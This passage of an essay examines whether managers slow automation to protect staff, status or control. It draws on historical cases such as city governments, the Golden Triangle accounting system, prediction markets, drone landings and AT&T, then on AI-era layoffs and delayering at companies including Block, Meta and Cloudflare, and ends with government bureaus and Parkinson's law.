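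Despite these results, the management writer Peter Drucker made a similar forecast in 1988, expecting American organizations to lose more than 60% of their middle managers within a decade. Companies did begin to cut. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (2002) report in *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing* that middle managers made up 5% to 8% of the workforce but 17% of dismissals between 1989 and 1991. Computers made these cuts easier, but recession and foreign competition also gave companies reasons to make them.

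### Who controls the computers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer suspected that the sixteen studies had different findings because different people controlled the computers. Like Williamson, they thought managers want larger units, so they expected middle managers who controlled computing to use it to enlarge theirs. A computing project can bring a department technical staff, equipment and information that other departments lack. Executives want to cut costs and to depend less on middle managers, who can withhold or slant the information they pass upward.

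One of the earlier studies, of 110 manufacturers in New Jersey, fits this explanation. Authority over decisions moved down to plant managers when the computer was in the plant and up when it was at head office.

The kind of work matters too. Computers of that period could sort records and apply fixed rules, but they couldn't settle a dispute or judge an unusual request. Combining control with the kind of work, Pinsonneault and Kraemer expected these changes in the number of middle managers:

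| | Middle managers mostly do routine work | Middle managers mostly use judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives control computing | Large fall | Small fall |
| Middle managers control computing | Small rise | Large rise |

*Middle Management Downsizing* (1997) surveyed 155 city governments in the United States. Computing was associated with fewer middle managers where central executives controlled it and with more where middle managers did, even though the governments did much the same work. This is the most direct historical evidence connecting headcount to control of a technology.

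For example, a head of finance who chooses her department's software might buy a system that produces more reports for her clerks to analyze, while her chief executive might buy one that lets him see the accounts without asking her.

The survey doesn't prove that control caused the difference. A city with many middle managers may have left computing to them because its few executives had no time for it. If so, the number of managers would explain who had control. Part of the effect also came from the middle managers' roles, since a computer that can't do a manager's work won't replace her, however she feels about her status.

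Pinsonneault and Kraemer also followed two medium-sized Californian cities from 1985 to 1995, using 73 interviews and each year's budgets. They call the cities New City, which invested heavily in computers, and Old City, which lagged behind. Both had 88 middle managers in 1985. By 1990 New City had 113 and Old City 94, though New City's figure may count the staff of one merged department twice. By 1995 New City had 69 and Old City 71.

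In both cities the head of computing reported directly to the city manager, the appointed official who ran the government. Middle management still grew under this central control while revenue was rising. The cuts came after 1990, when a recession and the loss of state funding left both governments short of money. New City's manager recalled, "I used downsizing because I had no other option anymore."

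Computers did affect how the cuts were made. A new budgeting system let New City's manager watch each department's spending directly and eliminate two positions. A mapping system scheduled street repairs that middle managers in three departments had coordinated by hand, which helped the city merge the departments. Those three departments had 58 middle managers in 1990 and 31 in 1995. New City's population grew much faster than Old City's, so its number of middle managers per resident fell by about half over the decade, compared with 36% in Old City.

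In Old City, an aide to the city manager insisted that computers had played no part. The city had bought hand-held computers for reading water meters, which reduced errors, but the number of meter readers stayed at four. It had also hired a specialist to look after the new computer network.

Middle managers didn't run the computers in either city, so we can't tell from these cases whether they would have protected themselves if they had. But the cases suggest that an executive with full authority over a labor-saving technology may go years without taking the savings. New City's manager said that moving a few people out of management let the city tell its council and voters that it was adapting. An owner who isn't short of money might likewise let the finance head keep most of her forty staff and announce that AI has transformed her department.

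### Two sets of books

The management scholar M. Lynne Markus studied what managers do when someone else controls the technology. Markus (1980), in *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, reconstructed the history of an accounting system at a chemical and energy company that she calls Golden Triangle, which had sales of more than $3 billion. ("MIS" stands for management information system.)

Golden Triangle's divisions used to keep their own financial records. Divisional accountants recorded transactions as they saw fit and sent summaries to headquarters, so they could explain anything unusual before their superiors saw it. The new system put every transaction in a single database that accountants at headquarters could inspect whenever they liked. The divisional accountants still had to enter the data but no longer controlled it.

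Corporate accountants and data specialists designed the system and did not consult the divisions until 1974. It started in the largest division in January 1975 and was running in all the major divisions by the end of the year. Joining was supposedly voluntary, but a division that waited had to supply the same information by hand.

The resistance came after installation. For two years, one division kept its old ledgers alongside the new system, although this doubled the work of recording data. It blamed the system whenever the two disagreed, and stopped only when somebody carried the ledgers away. An accountant in the first division wrote angry memos in 1975 and 1977. Each led to a task force, and the second discussed whether to replace the system.

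There were also ordinary reasons to dislike the system. It broke down often, its reports came late, and an accountant might wait a week to learn that she had used an account that didn't exist. By March 1978 the company had fixed most of these faults. Markus found that the resistance was still going on about a year later, so she doubted that the faults had caused it.

Four years after installation, the dispute was about how far headquarters could use the system. The corporate accountants controlled the bookkeeping, and the divisions had grudgingly accepted the system for balance sheets and taxes. The divisions still refused to use it to analyze the profit on each product, although headquarters had wanted that analysis from the beginning.

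The desire to keep power explains this well, though perhaps not completely. An accountant with no interest in power might also have objected, because getting profit figures from the new system would have meant sorting every transaction under one of a thousand product codes, and the divisions already had a report that gave them those figures without extra work. Markus's later article, *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, compares explanations based on people's own traits, poor design, and how a design fits the organization around it. It favors the last, which can explain how the same system could please headquarters and anger a division.

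The divisional accountants at Golden Triangle wanted to decide what their superiors knew, which gave them what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Nobody there seems to have been defending a large staff. Staff size was a more visible motive at the second company Markus studied, a manufacturer she calls JHM. Production controllers at one of its plants wanted more staff and more influence with the plant manager, and Markus believes they resisted a new planning system hoping to get both.

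They got neither. While orders were low, they could plan production in their heads, so they lost little by refusing the system. When business recovered in early 1979, they could no longer keep track of everything, and three of the four controllers began using the system. Similarly, the finance head might hold out against AI through a quiet year, then find that she needs it when invoices surge.

Markus also expects managers to resist less when they lose power to a superior than to a colleague of the same rank, because people regard a superior's authority as more legitimate. At Golden Triangle, the corporate controller who introduced the system was a rival of the man who supervised the chemical divisions' accounts and had once hired him. A finance head might similarly accept a system overseen by the chief executive but fight it if the head of technology ran it.

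### Markets that contradict managers

A prediction market threatens a manager's reputation for judgment without threatening anybody's job. In a company's internal market, employees might trade a security that pays $1 if a product launches on time and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents implies about a 70% chance of an on-time launch. If the product's manager has promised the board that it will launch on time, everyone who can see the price knows her colleagues have doubts.

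In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company, which an earlier draft identifies as Koch Industries. The markets had some biases but still did better than other forecasting methods, according to Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). They did so even though few people traded, the rewards were small, and some traders had an interest in the outcome. At Google and Koch, securities also paid off roughly what they traded for on average, according to a discussion by Information Transfer Economics (2015).

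Companies nevertheless adopted prediction markets slowly, and the ones in the study dropped theirs. The economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of these markets, made this point in reply to the claim that the markets had worked. He attributes companies' reluctance to managers' concern for their status. Managers gain respect by appearing to know what will happen, and a market run by their subordinates can show that they don't. A manager who misses a deadline also can't easily call the delay unforeseeable if the market predicted it for months.

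If Hanson is right, managers blocked this technology more completely than Golden Triangle's accountants blocked theirs. They could because a market's forecast has no effect until a manager acts on it, and because a company can stop running a market without interrupting its business. Competition put little pressure on companies to keep their markets, since a rival with slightly better sales forecasts might waste less stock, but customers would hardly notice.

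Companies may have dropped prediction markets for reasons other than the one Hanson gives. A more accurate forecast may not be worth the hours employees spend trading, especially if it wouldn't have changed what the company did. Executives may also have worried that employees would bet on a project's failure and then help it fail. Comparing how long companies kept markets on different questions could help separate these explanations. If status was the obstacle, markets on outside matters, such as the demand for cars, should have lasted longer than markets on the company's own managers' deadlines. If the markets weren't worth the trouble, both kinds should have disappeared at about the same rate.

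### Pilots without cockpits

The US Air Force had fully trained pilots fly its Predator drones from the ground and land them by hand. The Army used sergeants trained only on drones, and installed equipment that landed the aircraft automatically. In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, criticized the Air Force for not following the Army. He complained that the Air Force had left automatic landing out of its Predator budget even though it had lost a third of the Predators it had ever bought, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

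Of the 195 Predators bought since 1994, 65 had been lost, according to Pentagon figures in Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009). Human error accounted for 36% of the aircraft lost in accidents, or about 23, and 15% of the accidents happened during landing. If 15% of the 65 losses also happened during landing, perfect automatic landing would have saved about ten aircraft. That would have been well worth having, but most of the losses had other causes.

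The Army's record was better, though the comparison is less clear than Young made it sound. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) notes that news outlets reported his numbers inconsistently and that his staff later issued corrections. The services also flew different aircraft. According to Adams (2005), the Air Force operated large ones such as the Predator, while the other services typically had smaller, cheaper ones. The military study she discusses analyzed each service's accidents separately, partly for this reason.

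Accident rates also generally fall as a type of aircraft accumulates flight hours. One comparison gave the Predator a rate of 14.2 aircraft per 100,000 flight hours, against 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack jet. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, object that the Predator had flown only about 141,000 hours by the end of the period, while the A-10 had flown more than four million. Some of the Predator's crashes would probably have happened under any landing policy because the aircraft was new.

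The policy on pilots led to a shortage of crews as well as to accidents. Predators can stay in the air so long that one flight may need several crews. StrategyPage's *The Great UAV Pilot Shortage* (2008) reports that the Air Force sometimes brought Predators home with fuel left because it had too few crews, whereas the Army had no shortage of operators.

This shortage helps to distinguish professional pride from a desire for headcount. A commander who only wanted more people under him would have welcomed the Army's use of sergeants, who are cheaper to train and easier to find. The Air Force's policy left drone units short of crews but reserved the flying for pilots. Many of the service's leaders were pilots themselves, so they may have sincerely believed that an aircraft needs one, and their own standing depended on that belief.

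Pride may be only part of the explanation. An experienced pilot might handle a rare emergency better than a sergeant with an autopilot, and retrofitting aircraft already in service costs money. But fifteen years after the first Predators, the Air Force was still landing them by hand, even though another branch of the military had a working alternative. The Air Force had no rival that could take its customers. The pressure to change came from Young, a superior who was leaving his post.

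This kind of pride could keep both decisions and jobs with people. But a finance head might be just as sure of her own judgment where an AI system makes fewer mistakes than she does.

### The telephone operators

The American telephone company AT&T automated more slowly than any of these organizations, for reasons that had little to do with managers' status. Inventors developed mechanical switching, which connects a call without a human operator, in the 1880s. AT&T began to replace its operators, who had once made up more than half of its workforce, in the late 1910s and took most of the century to finish (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

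Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T had trouble replacing its operators with machines because it had built a complex production system around them. Switching calls affected nearly everything else the company did, so it had to adapt both the machines and its own organization before they could work together. Until then, replacing the operators would have disrupted the work that depended on them. AT&T also had many supervisors who could lose rank along with their staff, which makes empire building easy to suspect, but the obstacles Feigenbaum and Gross found were different.

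Cost explains much of the remaining delay. Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the machines improved or markets grew. If supervisors' attachment to their staff had been the main obstacle, large cities would more likely have automated last, because the people who ran their exchanges had the most operators to lose. These managers may have objected anyway, but if so they didn't prevail.

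AT&T moved quickly by its own standards once the machines paid for themselves. It mechanized more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation*. AT&T had no serious rival in most of the places it served, which supports the view that owners can automate for the savings alone.

Operators kept their jobs for decades after the switch was invented, but this did little to keep people in charge of decisions. An operator connected the call that the customer requested, and the machine that replaced her did the same. In the terms used for the finance department, AT&T was automating a routine task, and people continued to make the decisions about its network throughout.

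The finance department also has interlocking systems, since its software has to match what the purchasing department orders, what the bank accepts and what the auditors check. These links would delay a new system even if the department's head were eager to install it, and they give a reluctant head a respectable excuse.

### Installation and use

Managers delayed these technologies longest where they themselves decided whether to adopt them. The companies that ran prediction markets could stop running them, and the Air Force could leave automatic landing out of its budget. Golden Triangle's divisional accountants couldn't refuse the new system, which reached them within a year. But they could still limit what headquarters did with it, because analyzing profits required knowledge and cooperation that the system couldn't supply.

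The accountants lost the routine bookkeeping first and held on longest to the analysis, which took more judgment. A department that resisted AI in the same way would give up routine tasks before decisions, which is partly good news for people who hope that managers will slow the handover to AI.

Protecting headcount appears as a motive less often than Williamson's and Graeber's theories suggest. It may explain how middle managers acted in the city governments where they controlled computing, and it played some part among the production controllers. The accountants were protecting their data, the pilots their profession, and the opponents of prediction markets, if Hanson is right, their reputations. This fits the laboratory evidence that people value control for its own sake.

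We can't tell from these cases how often resistance succeeds. When a manager quietly never buys a system, researchers have little to study, so successful resistance may be more common than the cases suggest. On the other hand, researchers interested in resistance have little reason to write about departments that installed software without a dispute, so the cases may overstate how often managers resist at all.

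### Where AI may differ

Older computers left judgment to people, and middle managers who controlled the computers could use the time saved to make more decisions. Pinsonneault and Kraemer therefore expected the number of middle managers to grow most in organizations where they ran the computers and did work that computers couldn't do. AI can also analyze the reports, answer unusual requests and recommend what to do about them. So a manager who uses AI to free her staff from routine work may find that it can do the more interesting work she had planned to give them.

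AI could also remove some of the obstacles that delayed AT&T. A mechanical switch could only connect calls, so the company had to rearrange other work around it. An AI system that reads ordinary documents and uses the same software as the clerks needs fewer changes in other departments, and it may be able to help make them. If technical delays shrink, managers' resistance would account for a larger share of the remaining delay, even if managers resist no more than before.

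Managers may find AI less humiliating than a prediction market. Everyone who trades in a market can see its forecast, but a manager can consult an AI system alone and present its answer as her own, which might even improve her reputation for judgment. The desire for status that led managers to reject better forecasts from markets could lead them to adopt better forecasts from AI, and their colleagues might not realize that a machine had made them.

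The result may again depend on who controls the technology, and this is less settled with AI than it was with mainframe computers. A finance head can subscribe to an AI service from her own budget and use it to produce more analysis, more projects and a case for more staff. Her chief executive can connect another system to the company's accounts and ask it which of her staff he needs. Some large companies have recently removed layers of management, which suggests that executives have begun to use their control, although the cities' experience shows that executives also cut managers when money is short. Because the chief executive can now buy AI too, the finance head can no longer keep it out just by refusing to buy it. She would also have to keep his system away from her department's records, and Golden Triangle's accountants lost control of their records in less than a year.

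## What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Many companies removed managers in 2025 and 2026, and several chief executives gave AI as a reason. But the cuts began before AI could do much of a manager's work, and a company that dismisses managers doesn't necessarily hand their decisions to AI. The cuts do seem to count against the idea that managers can protect their own jobs, let alone other people's.

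### Larger teams, fewer managers

Companies were already delayering (removing levels of management so that the remaining managers have more direct reports) before AI agents became common. *The Manager Mass Exodus* (Terrazas, 2025) analyzed 8,500 small and medium-sized businesses that used the payroll company Gusto from January 2019 to September 2024. These businesses had a little over three non-managers for each manager in 2019 and nearly six by 2024. At those ratios, a company of 100 people would have gone from about 23 managers to about 15.

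AI probably had little to do with this. The ratio began to rise sharply in early 2023, when inflation and high interest rates made companies watch their costs. It rose most in blue-collar and personal services, such as transport, warehousing, education and health. In information and professional services, where AI might have helped managers most, it rose by less than one over the five years.

Many small companies didn't dismiss anyone but gave a manager's team to another manager when she left, a Gusto economist explained in Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises*. Terrazas included only companies that used Gusto for the whole period. If some of them hired more workers under the same managers, their teams got larger without the companies removing a layer of management.

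Harter writes that in Gallup's surveys, the average number of direct reports per manager rose by nearly 50% between 2013 and 2025, which implies a starting average of about eight. The average grew by roughly 0.25 a year until 2024, then by 1.2 in a single year. AI could have contributed to that jump, but it came largely from a two-percentage-point rise in the share of teams with 25 or more people, and the typical manager's team did not grow.

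In *Workforce 2025* (2025), a survey of employees by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, 41% said their organization had cut management layers. The next survey, of more than 16,000 people, put the share of organizations that had cut management roles in the past year at 42% (Korn Ferry, 2026). These figures measure how common the cuts were but not how deep, because a company that removed one manager counts the same as one that removed a thousand.

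Managers can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their work. Axios suggests that companies cut managers partly to save money while they spend huge sums on AI. A chief executive who wants a $500,000 system might dismiss three managers to pay for it. Their decisions would go to the remaining managers rather than to AI, at least at first. But with more people to supervise, those managers would have less time to check what an AI system recommends.

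The remaining managers gain direct reports, which some may enjoy. But 55% of those in Korn Ferry's 2026 survey said they were exhausted, so the larger team may not feel like a promotion.

### Block, Amazon and Cloudflare

In February 2026 the payments company Block laid off about 4,000 people, or 40% of its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools and smaller, flatter teams had changed what it means to run a company. He also said that Block was not in trouble, and its gross profit had just risen 24% in a year (Munis, 2026, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*).

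Dorsey and Roelof Botha, of the investment firm Sequoia, explained the plan in an essay, *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They argue that companies need levels of management because one person can supervise only a few others, so information has to travel up and down through intermediaries. Block's employees mostly work remotely and leave written records of what they do. An AI system would use these records to keep a current picture of the company and share it with everyone. Specialists would build things, other employees would each take charge of a problem for a few months, and "player-coaches" would train people while still doing technical work. Block would have no permanent middle management.

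The plan also hands some decisions to AI. In one of the essay's examples, the system detects that a restaurant will soon be short of cash, puts together a short-term loan and offers it before the owner has looked for one. No product manager decides to create that offer. People would still handle ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and choices where a mistake could destroy the company. Dorsey and Botha expect parts of the plan to break before they work.

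Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reported that by August Block had beaten Wall Street's profit estimates and Dorsey said it was developing products faster. People who expect owners to override managers would predict these results. But a company that had hired too many people could also do better after a large cut, with or without AI. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reported that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its stock lagged.

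Investors gave other chief executives a reason to copy Dorsey, or at least his explanation. Kurtenbach (2026) reported that Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading after the announcement. A chief executive with $100 million in stock would gain $20 million from a 20% rise, if it lasted, while a department head would get almost none of that. The chief executive's gain would equal $5,000 for each of the 4,000 people dismissed, more than the $3,000 a year used as the value of a subordinate in the earlier examples.

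Amazon cut 14,000 corporate employees in late 2025 to "reduce bureaucracy" and "remove organizational layers". Months earlier its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained about well-intentioned middle managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything", Munis reports. In laboratory experiments, this desire for control seemed stronger than the desire for staff. Jassy saw it as a reason to remove such managers. A manager who insists on approving everything keeps her real authority for a while, but her superiors can easily see that she is the one slowing things down.

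The internet company Cloudflare cut about 20% of its staff while reporting record revenue. Matthew Prince, its chief executive, wrote that most of those who left were "measurers", his term for people in middle management, finance, law, internal auditing and revenue recognition (deciding when a sale counts as income). Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, reports that Prince kept the "builders", such as engineers, and that Cloudflare had a record number of openings in areas that drive growth.

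The finance head and her forty staff would all be measurers, as would an internal auditor, whose job is to find mistakes and fraud that others would rather hide. A company that cuts these people first could lose much of its ability to check what AI does, even if it keeps four-fifths of its employees.

The three cases support the view that chief executives can quickly override managers on staffing. It is less clear whether AI now makes the decisions that the people who left used to make. The cases are also unusual. Managers who quietly keep their staff don't make the news, and Goldman notes that technology companies with sophisticated systems have made the biggest changes, while most organizations are still in the early stages of adopting AI.

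### Making managers justify a hire

A chief executive can also limit empire building without dismissing anyone. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in a memo that teams asking for more people must first show why AI can't do the work. He also made AI use part of performance reviews.

Under the rule, the finance head has to convince her superior that AI isn't enough before she can hire another clerk. Without the rule, a superior who doubted she needed one would have to find out what AI can do in her department.

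The extra effort alone may not stop her from asking, in which case the rule restrains her only if her superiors often refuse. Suppose she values having a subordinate at $3,000 a year and a new clerk would stay for four years. The post is then worth $12,000 to her, and she would gain from spending $1,500 worth of time on a case as long as her superiors approved more than one request in eight.

They may find it hard to refuse, because she chooses the evidence and could test a system only on her strangest invoices.

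Such a rule is meant to restrain managers, but if a company applies it to vacancies as well as new posts, they might hold on more tightly to their existing staff until AI improves. In Haegele's model, managers hoard workers who are hard to replace. The worker in the earlier example produced 120 units, 20 more than a new hire. If the company refuses to hire anyone and the AI system produces only 60, the gap grows from 20 to 60 and the manager hoards three times as much.

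### Meta asks for managers again

Meta is the best-known case of a company that went too far. In 2023 it asked many managers and directors to take jobs without subordinates or leave. In January 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his senior executives went further with Project OT (Organization Transformation), a plan for AI to do much of the daily work of thousands of employees, overseen by small groups of staff. Executives considered shrinking many teams by up to 60%, according to the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026).

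Meta planned layoffs for May and November. On the night of May 19, hours before the first round, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta still laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff, and a disproportionate number of them were managers (Tronco, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks*).

By May, Zuckerberg's plan to replace Meta staff with AI, called Project OT, had run into serious trouble with both employees and the technology. Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). Outlook Business reported that Meta described Project OT as a scenario-planning exercise and said the company had moved thousands of people to new teams.

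Employees objected to software that would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents. According to TechSpot, they feared they were training their own replacements, filled internal forums with criticism and began to organize as workers. Jedlička expects this collective resistance, and it came from ordinary employees, not from managers protecting a large staff.

The agents also disappointed Meta's executives. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports that changes to Meta's code rose by 220% in a year, while new or updated features that reached users rose by only 36%. Each feature therefore took about 2.4 times as many code changes as before. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%, and employees spent 70% more time fixing such problems.

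Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could have gone ahead. His decision to stop fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that an institution has to take some account of people while it still needs their work. But he may have stopped only because he saw the productivity figures. If the agents had worked well, he would have had less reason to care about the protests.

In the spring Meta also moved about 7,000 employees, some of them former managers, to Applied AI, a new division that trains AI models and puts them into the company's products. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the division had 50 employees per manager. By September Meta was asking non-managers there whether they would like to lead teams again, four people told Business Insider. The offer was voluntary and applied to only one division, so the reversal was much smaller than the earlier cuts.

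In Tronco's account, the company asked for the return of managers, which is easier to explain by need than by status. At 50 people per manager, 7,000 people have only about 140 managers. Meeting each of 50 people for half an hour a week takes a manager 25 hours, and Applied AI's staff had just arrived from other parts of the company. Status could also explain the return if former managers missed their rank and asked for it back, or if directors wanted another level beneath them.

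Klaric (2026) reports in *The Pulse* that some other teams at Meta also struggled after losing 30% to 40% of their people, and that others lost engineers who knew things nobody else did. This supports the view that Meta had removed people it needed, although the evidence concerns engineers more than managers.

We could learn more from where Meta brings managers back. Need is the more likely reason if it adds them to the teams with the most failures and delays, and status is more likely if it adds them under the most influential directors regardless of how their teams are doing. In either case, the managers in Applied AI would be leading people who work on improving AI, so their return might speed up the handover to AI elsewhere.

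### The people companies didn't hire

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the records of about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counts firms as adopters if they advertised jobs for people to integrate generative AI into their work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The adopters had mostly slowed their hiring of juniors rather than dismissed more of them, so some of the people most affected had never worked there.

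Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a similar pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the payroll company ADP. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, a figure revised to 16% in a November 2025 update. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The researchers compared occupations within the same firms, so a general slump at a company can't easily explain the result.

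Managers might be protecting themselves by automating the work below them. A manager who stops hiring juniors saves money without dismissing anyone, and her own job is safe for now. But AI may just be better at beginners' tasks, such as writing simple code, and then a manager who wasn't trying to protect herself would make the same choice.

The pattern fits managers who want a quiet life better than managers who want a large staff, since juniors are the cheapest people to add. If managers at firms that adopted AI were pushing to hire juniors, they often failed. Many may not have had a choice, because a chief executive can freeze hiring.

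Managers fared worse than other workers in Terrazas's data on small businesses. Hiring of managers in late 2024 was 40% below its January 2022 level, while hiring of other workers was 11% below. This is compatible with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding on senior employees, because a senior employee in their data need not manage anyone. For example, an experienced engineer's job may be safe even if her manager's is not and new graduates struggle to get hired.

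A company can slow junior hiring without handing decisions to AI. The finance head can still decide which customers get credit after she stops hiring trainees. But people usually learn to make such decisions by working under someone who already does. If she hires no trainees for ten years and then retires, the company may have no employee who can judge the AI system's recommendations.

### Status from AI

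Managers would have less reason to resist AI if they gained rank from managing it as they do from managing people. Some companies have begun to treat agents as staff. In July 2026, Block released Buzz, a workspace that agents join as members and that logs their actions under their own identities, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, expects more companies to put agents on their organizational charts.

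It is hard to tell how common this already is. Ahuja said in October 2026 that she had heard of a couple of companies doing it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, 23% of managers said their own organization did it. Some of those managers may have been counting workflow diagrams that include software, which would bring little prestige to anyone.

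Companies also reward employees for using AI. Shopify considers AI use in reviews, and Amazon measures adoption first, then how much employees engage with the tools, then results such as time saved. An Amazon vice president told the same conference that revenue growth mattered more than any of these. That priority makes sense, because a leaderboard of employees' AI use will increase use whether or not it helps. Employees may compete to use computing time much as managers once competed for staff.

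Computing budgets may be getting scarce enough for a large one to show rank. The finance chief of Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software, said at the conference that the cost of AI "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't". If a company gives expensive models to some departments and cheaper ones to others, the finance head may want the expensive ones even for simple invoices. But being on a chart or having a large budget is only indirect evidence of prestige. It would be stronger evidence if managers with more agents were paid more or promoted faster, as managers with larger teams were at the manufacturer Smeets and Warzynski studied.

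Using AI can also lower a person's standing. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with more than 4,000 participants. People expected colleagues to think less of them if they used AI at work, and participants did judge workers who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than workers who got other kinds of help or none.

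In a hiring exercise, participants who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who did. The penalty for using AI also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. It should therefore weaken as more people use AI, unless heavy users start to look down on colleagues who can't work without it.

These experiments tested people who used AI to help with their own work. Colleagues might see a manager with fifty agents as powerful but think less of her competence if she asks a chatbot how to run her department. If so, the finance head has a reason to announce that her department runs on AI and to hide how often AI makes her own decisions. This is nearly the reverse of Narayandas and Zhang's symbolic adoption, in which a manager praises the system but doesn't use it.

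### Wide use and flat profits

Many more companies use AI than profit from it. In Gallup's third-quarter 2026 survey, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published that August, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

In Korn Ferry's 2026 survey, 79% of chief executives said AI had made work more efficient, compared with 51% of employees without subordinates. This may be because executives can see gains across the whole company, or because their managers tell them what they want to hear, as at the telecoms company where data scientists declared an unused system a success.

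Managers who keep surplus staff could help explain the flat figure, because a company doesn't save wages it still pays. But other explanations are possible, and each should leave different evidence.

| Why profits might not rise | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI makes costly mistakes | Employees spend more time on repairs |
| Other steps in the work are slower | More drafts or code, but few more finished products |
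| AI costs as much as it saves | Lower wage bills and higher computing bills |
| Competitors pass savings on to customers | Lower prices or better service |
| Employees keep the time they save | Easier days and the same output |
| Managers keep staff they don't need | Larger savings where someone above the manager controls staffing |

Meta shows clear signs of the first two. Its code grew much faster than its features, and its repair work grew too. The chief executive wanted the plan to succeed, so resistance by managers is an unlikely reason for that gap. The Synopsys executive's complaint fits an increase in computing costs. In Korn Ferry's survey, 62% reported significantly heavier workloads over the past two years, which gives little support to the idea that employees are enjoying the time they save.

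Some harm from the cuts may take longer to appear. Lichtenberg reports that one in three human resources leaders said their organizations had lost critical knowledge through AI-driven restructuring that the remaining staff could not replace. A company can save on wages at first but lose those savings years later if something breaks and no one left knows how it works.

We could estimate how much managers' resistance contributes by comparing companies that use the same AI tools for the same work but differ in who controls staffing. If profits rose at companies where the chief executive sets the size of each department but not where department heads set it, surplus staff would be a likely reason for the difference. The comparison would have to allow for mistakes like Meta's, because a chief executive who controls staffing can also cut people the company needs.

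## Government offices, where no competitor takes over

If managers' reluctance to give up staff delays AI anywhere, the delay should be longest in government. The finance head's company could lose customers to a cheaper rival or be bought by a stricter owner, but neither can happen to a government payments office. Citizens can't take their pension claims to another ministry, and an office that pays forty clerks to do work that software could do will usually get its funding renewed the next year.

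Hardly anyone in government gains personally by overruling a reluctant manager, either. In *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*, the economist William Niskanen defines a bureau partly by the rule that nobody can legally keep the difference between its revenue and its costs as income. So β, the share of any savings that goes to the person in charge, is close to zero for the manager, her superior and the minister, unless the government pays bonuses for saving money.

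Officials also help write the rules on their own work. An official who drafts the procedure for disability claims can require a caseworker to confirm each one, perhaps for good reasons. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, argue that American federal employees won good pay and job protection mainly through their unions' lobbying for favorable civil service laws, and less through their votes, since they were no more likely to vote than comparable private-sector workers. Such lobbying can cause delay even without status-seeking managers, because ordinary employees also want to keep their jobs.

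### Parkinson's seven officials

Parkinson (1955) described a civil servant, A, who feels overworked. A could resign, share the work with a colleague, or ask for two subordinates, C and D. He chooses the subordinates because a colleague would be a rival for promotion, while C and D make him more important. He asks for two because a single assistant would come to share his standing. When C and D complain of overwork, each gets two assistants. Seven people now do the work that one did, and all of them are busy because they send one another drafts. A stays late correcting the final draft, and the result is the same letter he would have written alone.

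The essay is satire, and its mock formula has staff growing by 5% to 7% a year regardless of workload. But it uses real figures. Britain's Admiralty, which ran the navy, had 2,000 officials in 1914 and 3,569 in 1928, a rise of 78%. Parkinson wrote that the navy lost a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships over the same years.

The figure for 1928, 3,569, is really from 1924. In March of that year a member of Parliament asked why the Admiralty had that many staff, according to Hansard (1924), the record of its debates. Headquarters had 3,289 by January 1926 (Hansard, 1926) and 3,195 by October 1927 (Hansard, *Personnel and Admiralty Staff*). So the number of officials rose steeply during the war and its aftermath, then fell by a tenth in three and a half years. At Parkinson's average rate of 5¾% a year, it would have risen to about 4,350.

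The size of the decline in ships depends on which ships one counts. The navy's effective list shrank by 14% between 1914 and 1925, while figures that a committee of MPs used in 1928 show a 36% fall in ships in commission or reserve.

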